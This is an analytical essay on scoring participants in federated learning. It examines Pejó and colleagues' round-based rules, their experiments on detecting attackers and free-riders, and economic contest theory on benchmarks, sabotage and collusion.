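The experiments used two standard image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 has 60,000 small colour images of objects, which are harder to classify. Pejó and colleagues trained two small neural networks on each dataset, a fully connected one with a hidden layer of 64 units and a convolutional one, which is better suited to images. They tested each of the four combinations with 2 of 5, 5 of 25 and 10 of 100 participants per round, making twelve scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times, with 100 rounds per run. A participant in the group of five joined about 40 rounds per run, while one in the group of 100 joined only about 10.

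To create participants of known quality, they gave everyone similar data and then replaced some of the labels with random ones. Participant n of N had each label randomised with probability

(N − n) / (N − 1).

With five participants, the probabilities are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. With 100 participants, adjacent probabilities differ by only about one percentage point, so no scoring method is likely to rank all the participants correctly.

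The measure of success was the Spearman correlation between the order of the scores and the true order. If d_n is the number of places by which participant n is out of position, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_n² / (N(N² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is 5-4-3-2-1 and the scores give 5-3-2-4-1. Participant 4 is two places off, participants 3 and 2 are each one place off, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A random order of five participants does at least this well about 12% of the time, so a single run with five participants is weak evidence that the scores rank participants well.

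The correlation was positive in all twelve scenarios and rose over the rounds. The ranking depended on both the task and the network. With 100 participants, the scores were still imprecise after 100 rounds, so Pejó and colleagues continued training to 250 rounds in an earlier version of the paper. The correlation then reached 0.90 for the convolutional network on CIFAR10 but only 0.12 for the fully connected network on MNIST. In the other two settings it was 0.31 and 0.79.

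A random ranking of 100 participants typically lands about 0.1 away from zero, so 0.12 is little evidence that the rules worked. These four figures also come from scores averaged over several runs, which smooths out much of the luck that would remain in a real project, where the model is trained once. The figure for digits may be low because the task is so easy that even a badly labelled dataset rarely spoils a round, but the experiment does not test this.

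The earlier version of the paper also makes a more modest claim, that the rules sort participants into coarse groups such as low, medium and high quality. Such groups might be enough to decide whom to investigate, but they seem a weak basis for paying the 40th participant more than the 41st.

### Tuning the rules and using the scores

Pejó and colleagues tried to improve the rules in four ways. They tested every combination of the three rules, and they added thresholds so that small differences between rounds would not count. They replaced the ±1 with the actual difference in improvement, and they ignored up to ten early rounds, when the model improves almost regardless of the data. They searched exhaustively but found only minor gains.

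They concluded that the original rules are close to the best of their kind. Counting every comparison as one point may help because it gives early rounds, with their huge gains, the same weight as later ones. The results of whole rounds may also contain only limited information about individuals, which no adjustment of the points can increase. They suggested that future work replace the rules with machine learning, which would test this.

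One proposed use of the scores is to improve the training itself. Each participant starts with a weight of 1. The server multiplies the weight by 1 + κ whenever a rule would add a point and by 1 − κ whenever a rule would subtract one. It then scales the combined update by the average weight of the round's participants. With κ = 0.2, the worked example would leave B and C at 0.64, A at 1, and D and E at 1.2. If the server next selected C and D, it would multiply their combined update by 0.92, even though neither participant's data was faulty.

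Pejó and colleagues tried κ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and report smoother training and higher final accuracy than without weights. But the weights tend to fall over time whatever the quality of the data. The Ugly only lowers them, and even one gain and one loss leave a weight at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its earlier value. The server therefore takes smaller and smaller steps, which engineers often do late in training anyway to smooth the result. The experiment's only baseline was no weighting. A comparison with a plain schedule of shrinking steps would have shown whether knowing who had good data made any difference.

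The three rules measured contributions less accurately than leave-one-out, which compares the model with and without one participant's update. The gap was widest with many participants. Leave-one-out needs the individual updates, which are hidden from the three rules, so the gap gives an idea of how much that information helps. Leave-one-out did not perfectly recover the true order of contributions either, even on simple tasks where participants had similar data.

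### Catching attackers and free-riders

For the detection experiments, Pejó and colleagues left everyone's labels intact and made one or more participants cheat. An attacker computed an honest update and sent its opposite. A free-rider sent an update of zero, the plain free-riding that Fraboni and colleagues studied. The table, calculated from the paper's appendix, shows how many points a single cheater's average score fell below the honest average. A negative number means the cheater scored higher.

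| Setting | Attacker among 5 | Among 25 | Among 100 | Free-rider among 5 | Among 25 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 25.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| "MC" | 27.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| "CM" | 27.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 16.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR10 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 6.6 | −0.8 |

(MC and CM are the remaining two combinations of network and dataset. The paper's main text and the caption of its appendix define them in opposite ways, so it is unclear which is which.)

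An attacker among five participants is easy to spot, with a score 23 to 27 points below the others. Among 100 participants, the gap shrinks to 1.4 to 5.7 points. An earlier version of the paper gives 1.4 to 5.0, but its appendix does not support the upper figure. Free-riders are harder to find in small groups, and with 100 participants the lone free-rider scored above the honest participants' average in two of the four settings.

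As with the group bonus, one participant's behaviour has less effect on the result of a larger round. In a round of two, an attacker roughly cancels the model's step. In a round of ten, an attacker cuts the step by only a fifth and a free-rider by a tenth, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in training. Each participant in the larger group also takes part in a smaller share of the rounds.

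Pejó and colleagues state that a single cheater always ranked in the bottom half, though the earlier version of their paper claimed this only for most scenarios. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with free-riders who scored above the honest participants' average.

They also report that statistical tests unanimously found a difference between honest and cheating participants, but the tests in the appendix are not unanimous. For one attacker among 100 on MNIST with the fully connected network, a standard comparison of averages gives a p-value of 0.25, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance a quarter of the time if the two groups did not differ.

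Some of the other tests cannot be right as printed. For the lone free-rider among 25 in the MC setting, the average score is −6.44, against −6.49 for everyone else, yet the test for a difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The Mann–Whitney test pairs each cheater's score with each honest score and counts how often the honest one is higher. With one cheater and four honest participants in each of ten runs, there are 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, so the count cannot exceed 400. The appendix reports 324 for attackers in the first setting, but the counts rise with each test, reaching 20,585 for free-riders in the last. They grow as if each test had included the scores from all the tests before it. If so, only the tests on attackers in the first setting are free of scores from other tests, and all the free-rider tests are affected.

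### Totals that the algorithm does not allow

The sum rule can also be used to check the appendix. With 100 participants, one attacker and the convolutional network on CIFAR10, the average honest score is −10.18 and the attacker's is −14.89, so the scores add up to 99 × (−10.18) − 14.89, or about −1,023. That is below −1,000, the lowest total possible with ten participants per round and 100 rounds. Even a total of −1,000 would require accuracy to fall in every round.

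In the appendix, eight of the ten cases with 100 participants in that setting have totals below −1,000. The ten cases have one to five attackers or free-riders. The totals in the other settings are possible but hard to believe, because even the smallest would require accuracy to fall in almost 80 of the 100 rounds while the models were supposed to be learning.

Longer training would explain some of the figures, but the paper gives 100 rounds for all the experiments. If the runs with 100 participants lasted 250 rounds, as in the earlier ranking experiment, a total of −1,023 would mean that accuracy fell in about 41% of rounds. That is close to the 39% over 100 rounds implied by the figures for one attacker among 25 in the same setting. Longer training would not explain the totals for two attackers among 25, which imply that accuracy fell in only 15 rounds instead of 39, although more sabotage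 should lower accuracy in more rounds.

The gaps among five participants are probably reliable, because they are very wide and the totals there are plausible. The small gaps among 100 participants deserve much less trust. If the runs were longer than stated, the rules also needed more evidence than the paper suggests to produce even those small gaps.

### Beyond the original experiments

The cheaters in these experiments were naive, as Pejó and colleagues acknowledge, and cheated in every round. The experiments also tested cheating and poor data separately, but a real server might face both at once. All the tasks involved images, and all the participants had similar data. When participants' data differs, a round might do badly on the test set only because its participants hold unusual cases, which may be the ones the model most needs.

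Someone must also supply the test set, and whoever does has great influence over the scores. Pejó and colleagues assume the test set is available and leave the question of its source to future work. In *Quality Inference*, a student project description from the 2024–25 academic year, Pejó still called it an open question whether the scores are useful as contribution scores.

In a follow-up, *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) adapt the rules to organisations that all take part in every round. They judge that the original rules do not detect misbehaviour accurately enough because those rules depend on random selection. Their server divides the participants into overlapping groups within each round and obtains one combined update per group. It then awards points by comparing each group with the others in the same round and with the groups in neighbouring rounds.

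Xhemrishi and colleagues tested this with 15 participants over 20 rounds on CIFAR10 and on a collection of skin-lesion images. When the participants had similar data, the new scores ranked them by label quality with a correlation of 0.94, just behind leave-one-out at nearly 1.00. When the data differed, the new scores did better than leave-one-out, with 0.79 against 0.61 on CIFAR10 and 0.68 against 0.58 on the skin images. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so those leads are less conclusive than they look. The paper's claim that the method beats leave-one-out at ranking is true only for the dissimilar data.

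They also had one to seven participants mislabel their data on purpose and measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when the server flags every attacker and nobody else. The new method scored at least 0.97 with similar data and between 0.72 and 0.91 with dissimilar data. The experiment did not include free-riders.

The improvement reduces privacy somewhat because the server sees the sums of smaller groups. Xhemrishi and colleagues design the groups so that no combination of sums within a round exposes an individual model, but they warn that the protection may weaken late in training. A participant's model then hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server could combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same one.

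## Judging a round against zero or against other rounds

A server needs a benchmark to call a round good or bad. The Ugly, an absolute rule, compares the round with zero, while the Good and the Bad, which are relative rules, compare it with neighbouring rounds. Once scores affect payment, the benchmark largely determines how much a participant risks by skipping the training and how often an honest participant loses money through bad luck.

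### The case for each benchmark

The Ugly rule judges a round against zero, which seems natural because a round that lowers accuracy has done harm. The rule works only if honest rounds nearly always improve the model and rounds with poor work often fail to. Early in training, both kinds of round improve the model. If a typical early round adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, a group in which half the members skip the training may still add seven, and nobody loses a point. Late in training, a typical round adds so little that chance alone can lower accuracy, and honest groups lose points almost as often as not.

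A fixed standard has the advantage that a group's score depends on its own round and not on how hard other groups worked. This is only roughly true, because each group starts from the model that earlier groups produced. If the previous round's gain was partly luck and some of it disappears, the next group may lose a point.

The model is at nearly the same stage in neighbouring rounds, and the server uses the same test set and training program. Whatever makes progress hard in round 50 probably makes it hard in round 51 too, so comparing the two rounds cancels it out, and the server doesn't need to know how much improvement to expect.

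The comparison is fair only if the neighbouring groups did typical work and could not influence one another's results. It also makes each group's score depend on its neighbours' work, so a good group between two excellent ones loses a point, and a mediocre group between two bad ones gains one.

### A contest between successive groups

The Good and the Bad are easier to understand as one rule. Let D_i be 1 if round i improved the model more than round i−1 did, and 0 otherwise. The Good gives each participant in round i D_i points, and the Bad takes away D_{i+1}. Together they give

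D_i − D_{i+1}.

This is +1 when a round's improvement is a local peak, −1 when it is a local trough and 0 otherwise. If three rounds add 1, 2 and 1 percentage points of accuracy, the middle round is a peak even though accuracy rises throughout.

Each pair of successive rounds is therefore a contest between their groups of participants. If the later group wins, each of its members gains a point and each member of the earlier group loses one. If the earlier group wins, no scores change. Every round except the first and last takes part in two contests, once as the later group and once as the earlier one, so its members' scores from those two contests are the same as if they gained half a point for each win and lost half a point for each loss.

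The points balance only if the same number of participants finish each round. If ten finish one round and eight finish a better one after it, ten participants lose a point and eight gain one. To balance the budget, the server would have to divide the ten lost points among the eight winners.

Comparing rounds with each other rewards and punishes honest groups by chance. If three rounds have the same expected improvement and independent noise, the middle round improves the model most a third of the time and least a third of the time. Its participants' scores therefore change two thirds of the time, even though everyone did the same work.

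When a participant joins two rounds in a row, its two points from comparing them cancel out, so the comparison gives it no reason to care which round does better. If the server picks 2 of 5 participants at random each round, a participant has a 40% chance of also being in the next one, so on average the Good and the Bad have only 60% of their full effect on its incentives. That share rises to 90% when the server picks 10 of 100, and falls to zero when everyone joins every round, as is usual among organisations.

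### How strongly each rule deters shirking

How much each rule deters free-riding depends on how much one shirker changes the odds of winning or losing points. The earlier group bonus example, with ten equal participants and training noise with a standard deviation of 1, lets us calculate this for all three rules. Suppose also that successive rounds have the same expected improvement and that nobody joins two rounds in a row.

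| Expected improvement, all train | Honest round punished by the Ugly | One shirker raises the chance of the Ugly by | One shirker lowers the chance of the Good by | One shirker raises the chance of the Bad by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (early) | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 (late) | 42% | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

When rounds usually improve the model by 3, the Ugly rule hardly deters shirking, because a round with a shirker still nearly always improves the model. When they usually improve it by 0.2, the rule punishes honest groups 42% of the time, and a shirker raises that rate only slightly. The rule deters best when the expected improvement is about as large as the training noise, which may be the case for only a short part of training.

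The deterrent from the Good and the Bad is nearly proportional to the expected improvement. This is useful because skipping training does the most damage when training would improve the model the most. Late in training, the Ugly deters slightly more than either the Good or the Bad alone, but less than the two together.

The same figures show how much a point must be worth to make training that costs £1 worthwhile.

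| Expected improvement | Value of a point, Ugly alone | Average fine on an honest participant per round | Value of a point, Good and Bad together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £472 | £0.64 | £6 |
| 1 | £39 | £6.25 | £18 |
| 0.2 | £128 | £54 | £89 |

Under the Good and the Bad, an honest participant's wins and losses balance, so its average fine is zero. This makes the two rules much easier to reconcile with individual rationality, although a participant who dislikes risk may still object to winning or losing £89 by luck in two rounds out of three. Contests between groups do not solve free-riding within a group, because a shirker still shares its round's score with nine others.

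The relative rules look better under the assumption that every round has the same expected improvement. If the expected improvement instead halves each round, from 6 to 3 to 1.5, the middle group almost never improves the model more than the group before it, and the group after it seldom improves the model more than the middle group does. A shirker in the middle round then loses 0.061 points on average from the Good and the Bad together, compared with the 0.168 the table implies. A loss of 0.061 is still about thirty times what the shirker loses under the Ugly.

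### When a rival is a better benchmark than a standard

Economists studied the same choice in the early 1980s, with workers in place of groups. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, wanted to explain why firms so often reward people for outdoing their colleagues, for example with promotions. In their model, two workers each choose how much to invest in their own productivity, luck raises or lowers their output, and the one who produces more gets the larger of two prizes. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more equals

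(W_1 − W_2) × g(0),

where W_1 and W_2 are the prizes for winning and losing. The term g(0) is the density of the difference in luck at zero, which measures how likely a close contest is. It appears because a little extra effort only changes the result of a close contest. If each worker's luck has a standard deviation of 1, g(0) is 0.282. A participant who supplies a tenth of an expected improvement of 1 shifts the odds by a tenth of that, which is the 0.028 in the table.

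Lazear and Rosen found that prizes, payment by output and a bonus for beating a fixed standard can all lead to the efficient amount of effort if workers don't mind risk. If they do mind it, the amount of luck in each scheme matters. Let s² be the variance of a worker's own luck and u² the variance of luck that affects everyone alike, such as a bad year for the whole firm. A worker judged against a fixed standard faces both kinds, so the total variance is s² + u². A contest removes the shared luck but adds the rival's own, so the total is 2s². A contest is therefore less noisy than a fixed standard only if shared luck varies more than individual luck.

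In federated learning, the stage of training acts as shared luck because it affects all neighbouring groups and the server cannot predict exactly how much. Early in training, this effect is much larger than the training noise, which favours comparison with neighbours. Later, expected improvement hardly changes from round to round, so most of the remaining variation is each round's own noise, and a fixed standard does better. The bottom row of the deterrence table shows this, with 0.008 for the Ugly and 0.006 for a single comparison.

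Holmström put the general point bluntly in the paper that also explained free-riding in teams: "Competition per se is worthless." A rival's result is useful only for what it reveals about the conditions that both faced. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved three results along these lines, for an employer who is indifferent to risk and identical workers who dislike it:

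- If there is no shared luck, the best individual contracts beat the best contest.
- If shared luck varies enough, the best contest beats the best individual contracts.
- With enough contestants, a contest does as well as if the employer could observe the shared luck directly.

The last result is the most attractive for a server, because it would make up for not knowing what improvement to expect, but it is also the hardest to apply to rounds. Green and Stokey's workers compete at the same time under the same conditions, so each additional contestant gives more information about those conditions. Rounds happen one after another, so to get more contestants the server has to use rounds further away, which had different conditions. The Good and the Bad compare each round with only two others.

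Their finding that the best contest does not depend on how the shared luck is distributed carries over better. An employer can design the contest without knowing this distribution, which they note helps when conditions keep changing. A server running a new kind of model has the same problem, and it can apply the Good and the Bad from the second round on without any history.

Luck may also run in opposite directions in neighbouring rounds, which counts against relative rules. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, survey this literature using a model of two agents who can each succeed or fail. If the agents' results tend to rise and fall together, the cheapest scheme pays an agent for succeeding when the other fails. If one tends to succeed when the other fails, the cheapest scheme pays them only when both succeed.

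Round improvements may well belong to the second kind. Suppose luck lasts only one round, say because the last few batches of examples happen to suit the test set and the next round's training undoes the effect. The same luck then raises one improvement and lowers the next by the same amount. The difference between neighbouring improvements has three times the variance of a single improvement, compared with twice if the improvements were independent. In the middle row of the table, a shirker would then change the chance of the Good by 0.023 instead of 0.028. If all luck were permanent, the improvements would be independent. Real training is probably somewhere in between, and a server could find out by checking whether bad rounds tend to follow good ones after allowing for the overall trend.

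### Rewards that adjust to the difficulty

Flexibility matters as well as risk, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, argue that it is the main attraction of competitive pay. A teacher who sets an exam of unknown difficulty cannot say in advance how good a mark of 80 will be, but can still grade by rank. In their model, a common factor determines how productive everyone's effort is, and workers learn it before deciding how hard to work. The reward for extra effort in a contest is proportional to that factor, so people work hardest when their effort is most productive. Under a fixed quota, the reward for extra effort depends instead on how close the worker is to the quota.

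The table shows the same pattern. From the early row to the late one, expected improvement and the deterrent from the Good both fall in the ratio 15:5:1. The Ugly acts as a quota of zero, and its deterrent rises and then falls.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz also compare prizes with penalties. In a large contest, a prize for the best performer motivates people poorly, because someone who does nothing gives up only a small chance of winning. A penalty for the worst performer works better, because the less people do, the more likely they are to be penalised. This seems to favour a rule that ranks, say, ten successive rounds and fines only the worst.

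But a lone shirker in a round of ten cannot guarantee that its group loses. With an expected improvement of 1 in every round, shirking would raise its group's chance of finishing last from 10% to only about 11.5%. The result depends on each contestant producing its own output, and here each contestant is a group.

The theory also assumes that contestants are alike. Lazear and Rosen show that contests between workers of different ability are generally inefficient, and that weaker workers will not choose a weaker league, because they are better off competing in the stronger one. Random selection helps because groups of ten drawn from the same pool are fairly similar even if the participants are not. A group with one exceptionally large hospital may still start with an advantage. If the server ran separate contests for organisations with good and poor data, those with poor data would have reason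 to claim that theirs was good.

### Sabotage

A worker can win a contest by doing well or by making a rival do badly. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, showed that when pay depends on comparisons, firms may do better with a smaller gap between high and low pay, because colleagues then have less reason to undermine one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review the evidence from settings including sport, war and competition for promotion. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, investigate how sabotage can also make a contest worse at identifying the best contestants.

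A later group can beat an earlier one only with a better round, but an earlier group can sabotage a later one, which has to build on the model it receives. The earlier group could, for instance, send updates that raise test accuracy briefly but leave the model in a state from which further training lowers it. It would then have a good chance of being a peak, and the next group might lose points under both the Bad and the Ugly.

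This attack takes skill and probably several accomplices in the same round, because each participant has only a tenth of the weight. The Ugly alone would not reward it, because under that rule a group gains nothing when the next group does badly. Lazear's remedy, smaller differences in pay, would mean making each point worth less, which would also weaken the deterrent against shirking.

### Holding back and colluding

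A group could hold back so that the next group looks better. Each member loses a point if the next round beats theirs, so they would not do this for their own benefit, but they might do it for friends. Suppose ten accomplices each lose a point so that ten in the next round each gain one. If points are simply money, they make no profit overall. But if the server pays out positive scores and cannot collect on negative ones, the accomplices can take the losses on accounts they are willing to abandon and collect the gains on the others. One person with many phones could do this without trusting anyone else.

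A participant can also gain by delaying its own contribution. Suppose round 1 was exceptionally good, and participant X is in rounds 2 and 3 but not in 1 or 4. The contest between rounds 2 and 3 cancels out for X, so its score depends only on round 2's contest with round 1, which it has almost certainly lost, and round 3's contest with round 4. X therefore loses practically nothing by skipping the training in round 2. If round 3 then recovers the progress that round 2 missed, round 3 looks better and round 4 is less likely to beat it. In the running example, with an expected improvement of 1, X avoids a round of training and raises its expected score by 0.028 points.

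Collusion among all participants is a more serious threat. The points from the Good and the Bad add up to zero however hard participants work, so they can all agree to do half as much without losing any points as a group. Fleckinger and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by working, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither worked.

If agents can make side payments, for example by having the winner compensate the loser, they can escape the dilemma at the employer's expense, so the employer has to offer more. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time if it works and a fifth of the time if it shirks. Under the survey's formulas, the bonus for succeeding while the other fails has to be 6.7 times the cost of effort if the agents act separately, and 11.1 times if they can collude.

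The three rules offer even less protection than this, because they don't punish a round that changes nothing. If all participants return the model unchanged in every round, every improvement is exactly zero. No round beats another and none falls below zero, so everyone finishes with a score of 0. Honest participants finish below zero on average because of the Ugly, so a group that does no training scores better on average than an honest one. Changing the Ugly's condition from ω_i < 0 to ω_i ≤ 0 would punish these rounds, but the participants could avoid the punishment by training just enough to produce a small improvement each time.

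Such an agreement would be fragile in a large group. When nobody else trains, a single participant who does will probably make that round a peak and earn a point for everyone in it. Phone owners who have never met could hardly prevent that. A consortium of eight banks that meets every month could keep an agreement much more easily, because its members can punish anyone who breaks it.

### After a lucky round, and after the model stops improving

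In Lazear and Rosen's contest, neither worker knows the other's result before choosing how much to invest. When rounds are judged against each other, the later group may know the earlier group's result, because participants receive the shared model after every round and anyone with suitable test data can measure how much the last round improved it.

If the expected improvement is 1 and the last round achieved exactly that, a shirker lowers its group's chance of winning from 50% to 46%. If the last round achieved 3, a shirker lowers the chance from 2.3% to 1.8%, a drop about an eighth as large. Shirking also has little effect after a very bad round, because the next group will almost certainly beat that round anyway. Averaged over all possible previous rounds, the effect is still the 0.028 in the table, but a participant who knows the previous result can choose to shirk when it matters least.

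The Bad is less vulnerable to this because nobody yet knows how the following round will turn out. The server could prevent such timing altogether by withholding the results and the models until training finished. But participants need the current model to train on, so the server can do this only if training takes place in secure hardware, as in Google's newer keyboard system.

Once the model has stopped improving, one participant's training makes no difference to the expected result, so none of the rules can deter shirking. The Ugly still punishes about half of all rounds, and the Good and the Bad still move points around at random. The server should stop scoring at this stage, and arguably stop training, but it takes time to recognise that improvement has stopped. With an expected improvement of 0.2 per round and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average improvement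 takes about 100 rounds to reach two standard errors above zero, so a server that checked sooner could easily mistake slow progress for none.

### Choosing a better benchmark

One remedy is to require a minimum margin of victory, so that a small difference does not count as a win. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that this generally improves a two-person contest between workers who dislike risk. A small margin removes many prizes that luck alone would have decided but hardly weakens the incentive to work. In the running example, suppose a round must beat the previous one by at least 1 to earn a point. With an expected improvement of 1, honest groups then win 24% of the time, down from 50%. The effect of a shirker falls proportionally less, from 0.028 to 0.021.

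The threshold has to suit the noise, so the server must know how large the noise is. Under the Ugly, if accuracy has to fall by more than 1 before anyone loses a point, the late-stage rate of punishing honest groups drops from 42% to 12%, but a shirker's effect also drops by half. In the early stage, the threshold makes the rule even weaker.

Using the actual improvements in place of ±1 avoids the problem of hopeless contests. Suppose each participant receives ω_i − ω_{i−1} from one comparison and pays ω_{i+1} − ω_i in the other. The round's score is then

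2ω_i − ω_{i−1} − ω_{i+1},

which is twice the amount by which the round beat the average of its two neighbours. Shirking costs the same whether the previous round was ordinary or exceptional, so the timing trick no longer works. But the shape of the learning curve now affects the scores. Improvements of 30, 15 and 7 give the middle round 30 − 30 − 7 = −7, although nobody did anything wrong, whereas the ±1 rules give it 0. Unlimited scores also make sabotage more profitable. An attacker who ruins the model in one round and lets accomplices repair it in the next could earn them 40 points each, where the Good would give them one.

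Participants in the tuning experiments of Pejó and colleagues did not react to the rules, so the experiments do not show whether either change would improve deterrence.

Comparing a round with the average of several others reduces both the noise and the influence of any single group. If each round has independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the difference falls from 2 when comparing with one other round to 1.1 when comparing with the average of ten. But if the expected improvement is 1 in the current round and shrinks by 5% a round, the previous ten rounds would average about 1.34, an unfairly high threshold that honest groups would beat only 37% of the time. If the server instead uses the five rounds before and the five after, the decline mostly cancels out and the average is 1.01.

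If a round earns +1 for beating this average and −1 for missing it, a shirker loses about 0.076 points, compared with 0.056 under the Good and the Bad. Some of that advantage comes from scoring every round, since the original pair leaves about a third of them unscored. The larger benefit is fairness after a lucky round. A round that adds 3 instead of 1 would raise the bar by 0.2 for each of its ten neighbours, whereas the Good makes the next group beat 3. The drawbacks are a delay of five rounds before anyone receives points and a points total that is no longer exactly zero.

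The best benchmark would be the improvement an honest group should achieve at each stage, known in advance. This absolute standard would change with the difficulty but would not depend on other groups' luck. A shirker would raise the chance of missing it by 0.118, 0.040 and 0.008 in the three rows of the table, about 1.4 times its effect on the Good. Participants would have no reason to sabotage other groups or wait for them, since no other round would affect their score.

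The obstacle is that the curve depends on the data quality that the scores are meant to reveal. This "chicken-egg problem" led Pejó and colleagues to their simple rules. If the server takes the curve from an earlier project with the same participants, those who slacked off in that project will have lowered their own target.

A server could try to estimate the curve and the participants' contributions together, by assuming that the curve is smooth and looking for participants whose rounds tend to be above or below it. This can reveal differences between participants, but not the overall level. An average improvement of 1 fits a curve of 1 with ten participants who all do as they should, but it fits a curve of 1.5 equally well if each of the ten falls short by 0.05. If everyone slacks off equally, the server will therefore treat that as normal.

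To set the level, the server needs results from participants it can trust. It could occasionally run rounds on its own staff's devices, or pay a few organisations to train under supervision, and measure how much those rounds improve the model. The trusted participants' data would have to be similar to the other participants' data and just as good. A phone maker might manage this with volunteers, but a group of hospitals would first have to agree on which of them to trust.

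## How the choice of participants blurs the scores

Even a perfect benchmark measures only whole rounds. A server that sees only combined updates can tell a round's participants apart only if they also join other rounds with different partners. Suppose a hospital with badly labelled scans joins rounds 3, 8 and 15, and all three score poorly. If nobody else took part in all three, the server has reason to suspect the hospital. Random selection varies the partners, but it also adds noise to the scores, because a careful participant may repeatedly be grouped with careless ones.

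A simple model shows how much of a participant's quality comes through. Let u_n be the quality of participant n and ū the average over all N participants. Suppose that a round's result, after allowing for the stage of training, is the average quality of its b members. Then the rounds that n joins will, in the long run, beat the average round by

(u_n − ū)/b × (N − b)/(N − 1).

The expression divides by b because n is only one of b members. The other factor reflects that a good participant cannot be its own partner, so its partners are slightly worse than average. With 2 of 5 participants per round, 37.5% of a quality advantage shows up in the results, and with 10 of 100 only 9% does. If everyone joins every round, b equals N and the expression is zero, so no scoring formula can separate the participants.

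### Company, frequency and timing

Participant selection adds noise to a participant's score by varying the quality of the others in its rounds, the number of rounds it joins, and whether those rounds come early or late in training.

Some participants join many more rounds than others. If the server picks 10 of 100 participants at random in each of 100 rounds, a participant joins 10 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. About six of the 100 will join five rounds or fewer, and about seven will join 15 or more. Most scores are negative under the three rules, so a participant who joins more rounds usually ends up with a lower total, even if its data is good.

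A participant's score depends partly on when they take part. Late in training, chance alone often lowers accuracy, so participants whose rounds mostly come late are punished more often under the Ugly. Timing affects the Good and the Bad less because they compare neighbouring rounds. It would have a much larger effect on a rule that added up the raw improvements, because whoever joined the first round would start with a large lead.

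Suppose the Ugly is the only rule in use, and 10 of 100 equally good participants are chosen in each of 100 rounds. Suppose also that the chance of an honest round lowering accuracy climbs steadily from zero to 42%, the late-stage figure used earlier. The average participant then loses 2.1 points. Totals vary because some participants are chosen more often than others (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), because some are chosen in later rounds (0.4), and because chance affects which rounds lower accuracy (1.2). A participant who skipped the training every time would lose only about 0.2 points more than an honest one.

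The server can remove most of the frequency effect by dividing each total by the number of rounds the participant joined. Pejó and colleagues rank participants by undivided totals. However, an average over five rounds is about 1.7 times as noisy as an average over 15, so many participants who joined few rounds will land at the top and bottom of a ranking by average. A server that pays the top ten would then partly be rewarding participants for being picked rarely.

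### How clearly one participant stands out

The same model gives a formula for how far a participant's average result stands out from the noise. Over I rounds, participant n joins about K = Ib/N of them. In each, its own quality shifts the result by (u_n − ū)/b. The other members shift it at random, with a variance of about σ_u²/b, where σ_u is the standard deviation of quality across participants. Averaging over K rounds divides that variance by K. The shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise is then

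(u_n − ū)/σ_u × √(I/N).

The result does not depend on the group size b, because participants appear more often in larger rounds but each appearance gives less information, and these effects cancel.

Training noise changes this. If every round's result also varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ_e, the noise variance in each round becomes σ_u²/b + σ_e², and the ratio becomes

(u_n − ū) × √(I/N) / √(σ_u² + bσ_e²).

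The table gives the results of both formulas for a participant one standard deviation better than average, in the three settings that Pejó and colleagues used. The two levels of training noise are invented.

| Selected per round, over 100 rounds | Rounds joined (standard deviation) | No training noise | σ_e half of σ_u | σ_e equal to σ_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40 (4.9) | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
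| 5 of 25 | 20 (4) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 of 100 | 10 (3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A ratio of 2 or more rarely arises by chance, but about one average participant in six would reach a ratio of 1 by luck. With 100 participants, a server can therefore hardly tell a merely good participant from an average one, even if training adds no noise. This fits the detection results, in which a lone cheater stood out clearly among five participants but barely among 100.

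The formula is rough for five participants because it treats a participant's partners as independent draws from a large crowd, when there are only four possible partners. If the five qualities are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and there is no training noise, the formula gives 6.3 for the best participant. An exact calculation, which compares the average of that participant's rounds with the average of all rounds, gives about 10. The formula is also not valid when b is close to N.

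How much a large group blurs the scores depends on where the training noise comes from. The table assumes that σ_e is the same for all group sizes, which would be true if the noise came mostly from the test set or the state of the model. Pejó and colleagues instead assume that each participant's update has its own independent error. These errors partly cancel in the average, so bσ_e² stays constant and large rounds are no worse than small ones. Real training probably has both kinds of noise.

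The number of rounds per participant matters most. The server would need 2,000 rounds to distinguish 100 participants as clearly as it distinguishes five after 100 rounds. In Google's Japanese keyboard training, 8.5 million phones contributed over 3,000 rounds. A phone one standard deviation better than average would have a ratio of about 0.02, which is too low for any scoring rule based on group results to rank the phones.

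The formula also helps interpret the published rankings. A ratio of s corresponds to a correlation of roughly s/√(1 + s²) between a participant's average result and its true quality. Without training noise, 100 participants and 100 rounds give an s of 1 and a correlation of about 0.71. Pejó and colleagues extended training to 250 rounds in the earlier version of their paper, which raises s to 1.6 and the correlation to about 0.85. Their best figure there was 0.90, higher than expected from a single run, probably because they averaged the scores over several runs.

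### Solving for everyone at once

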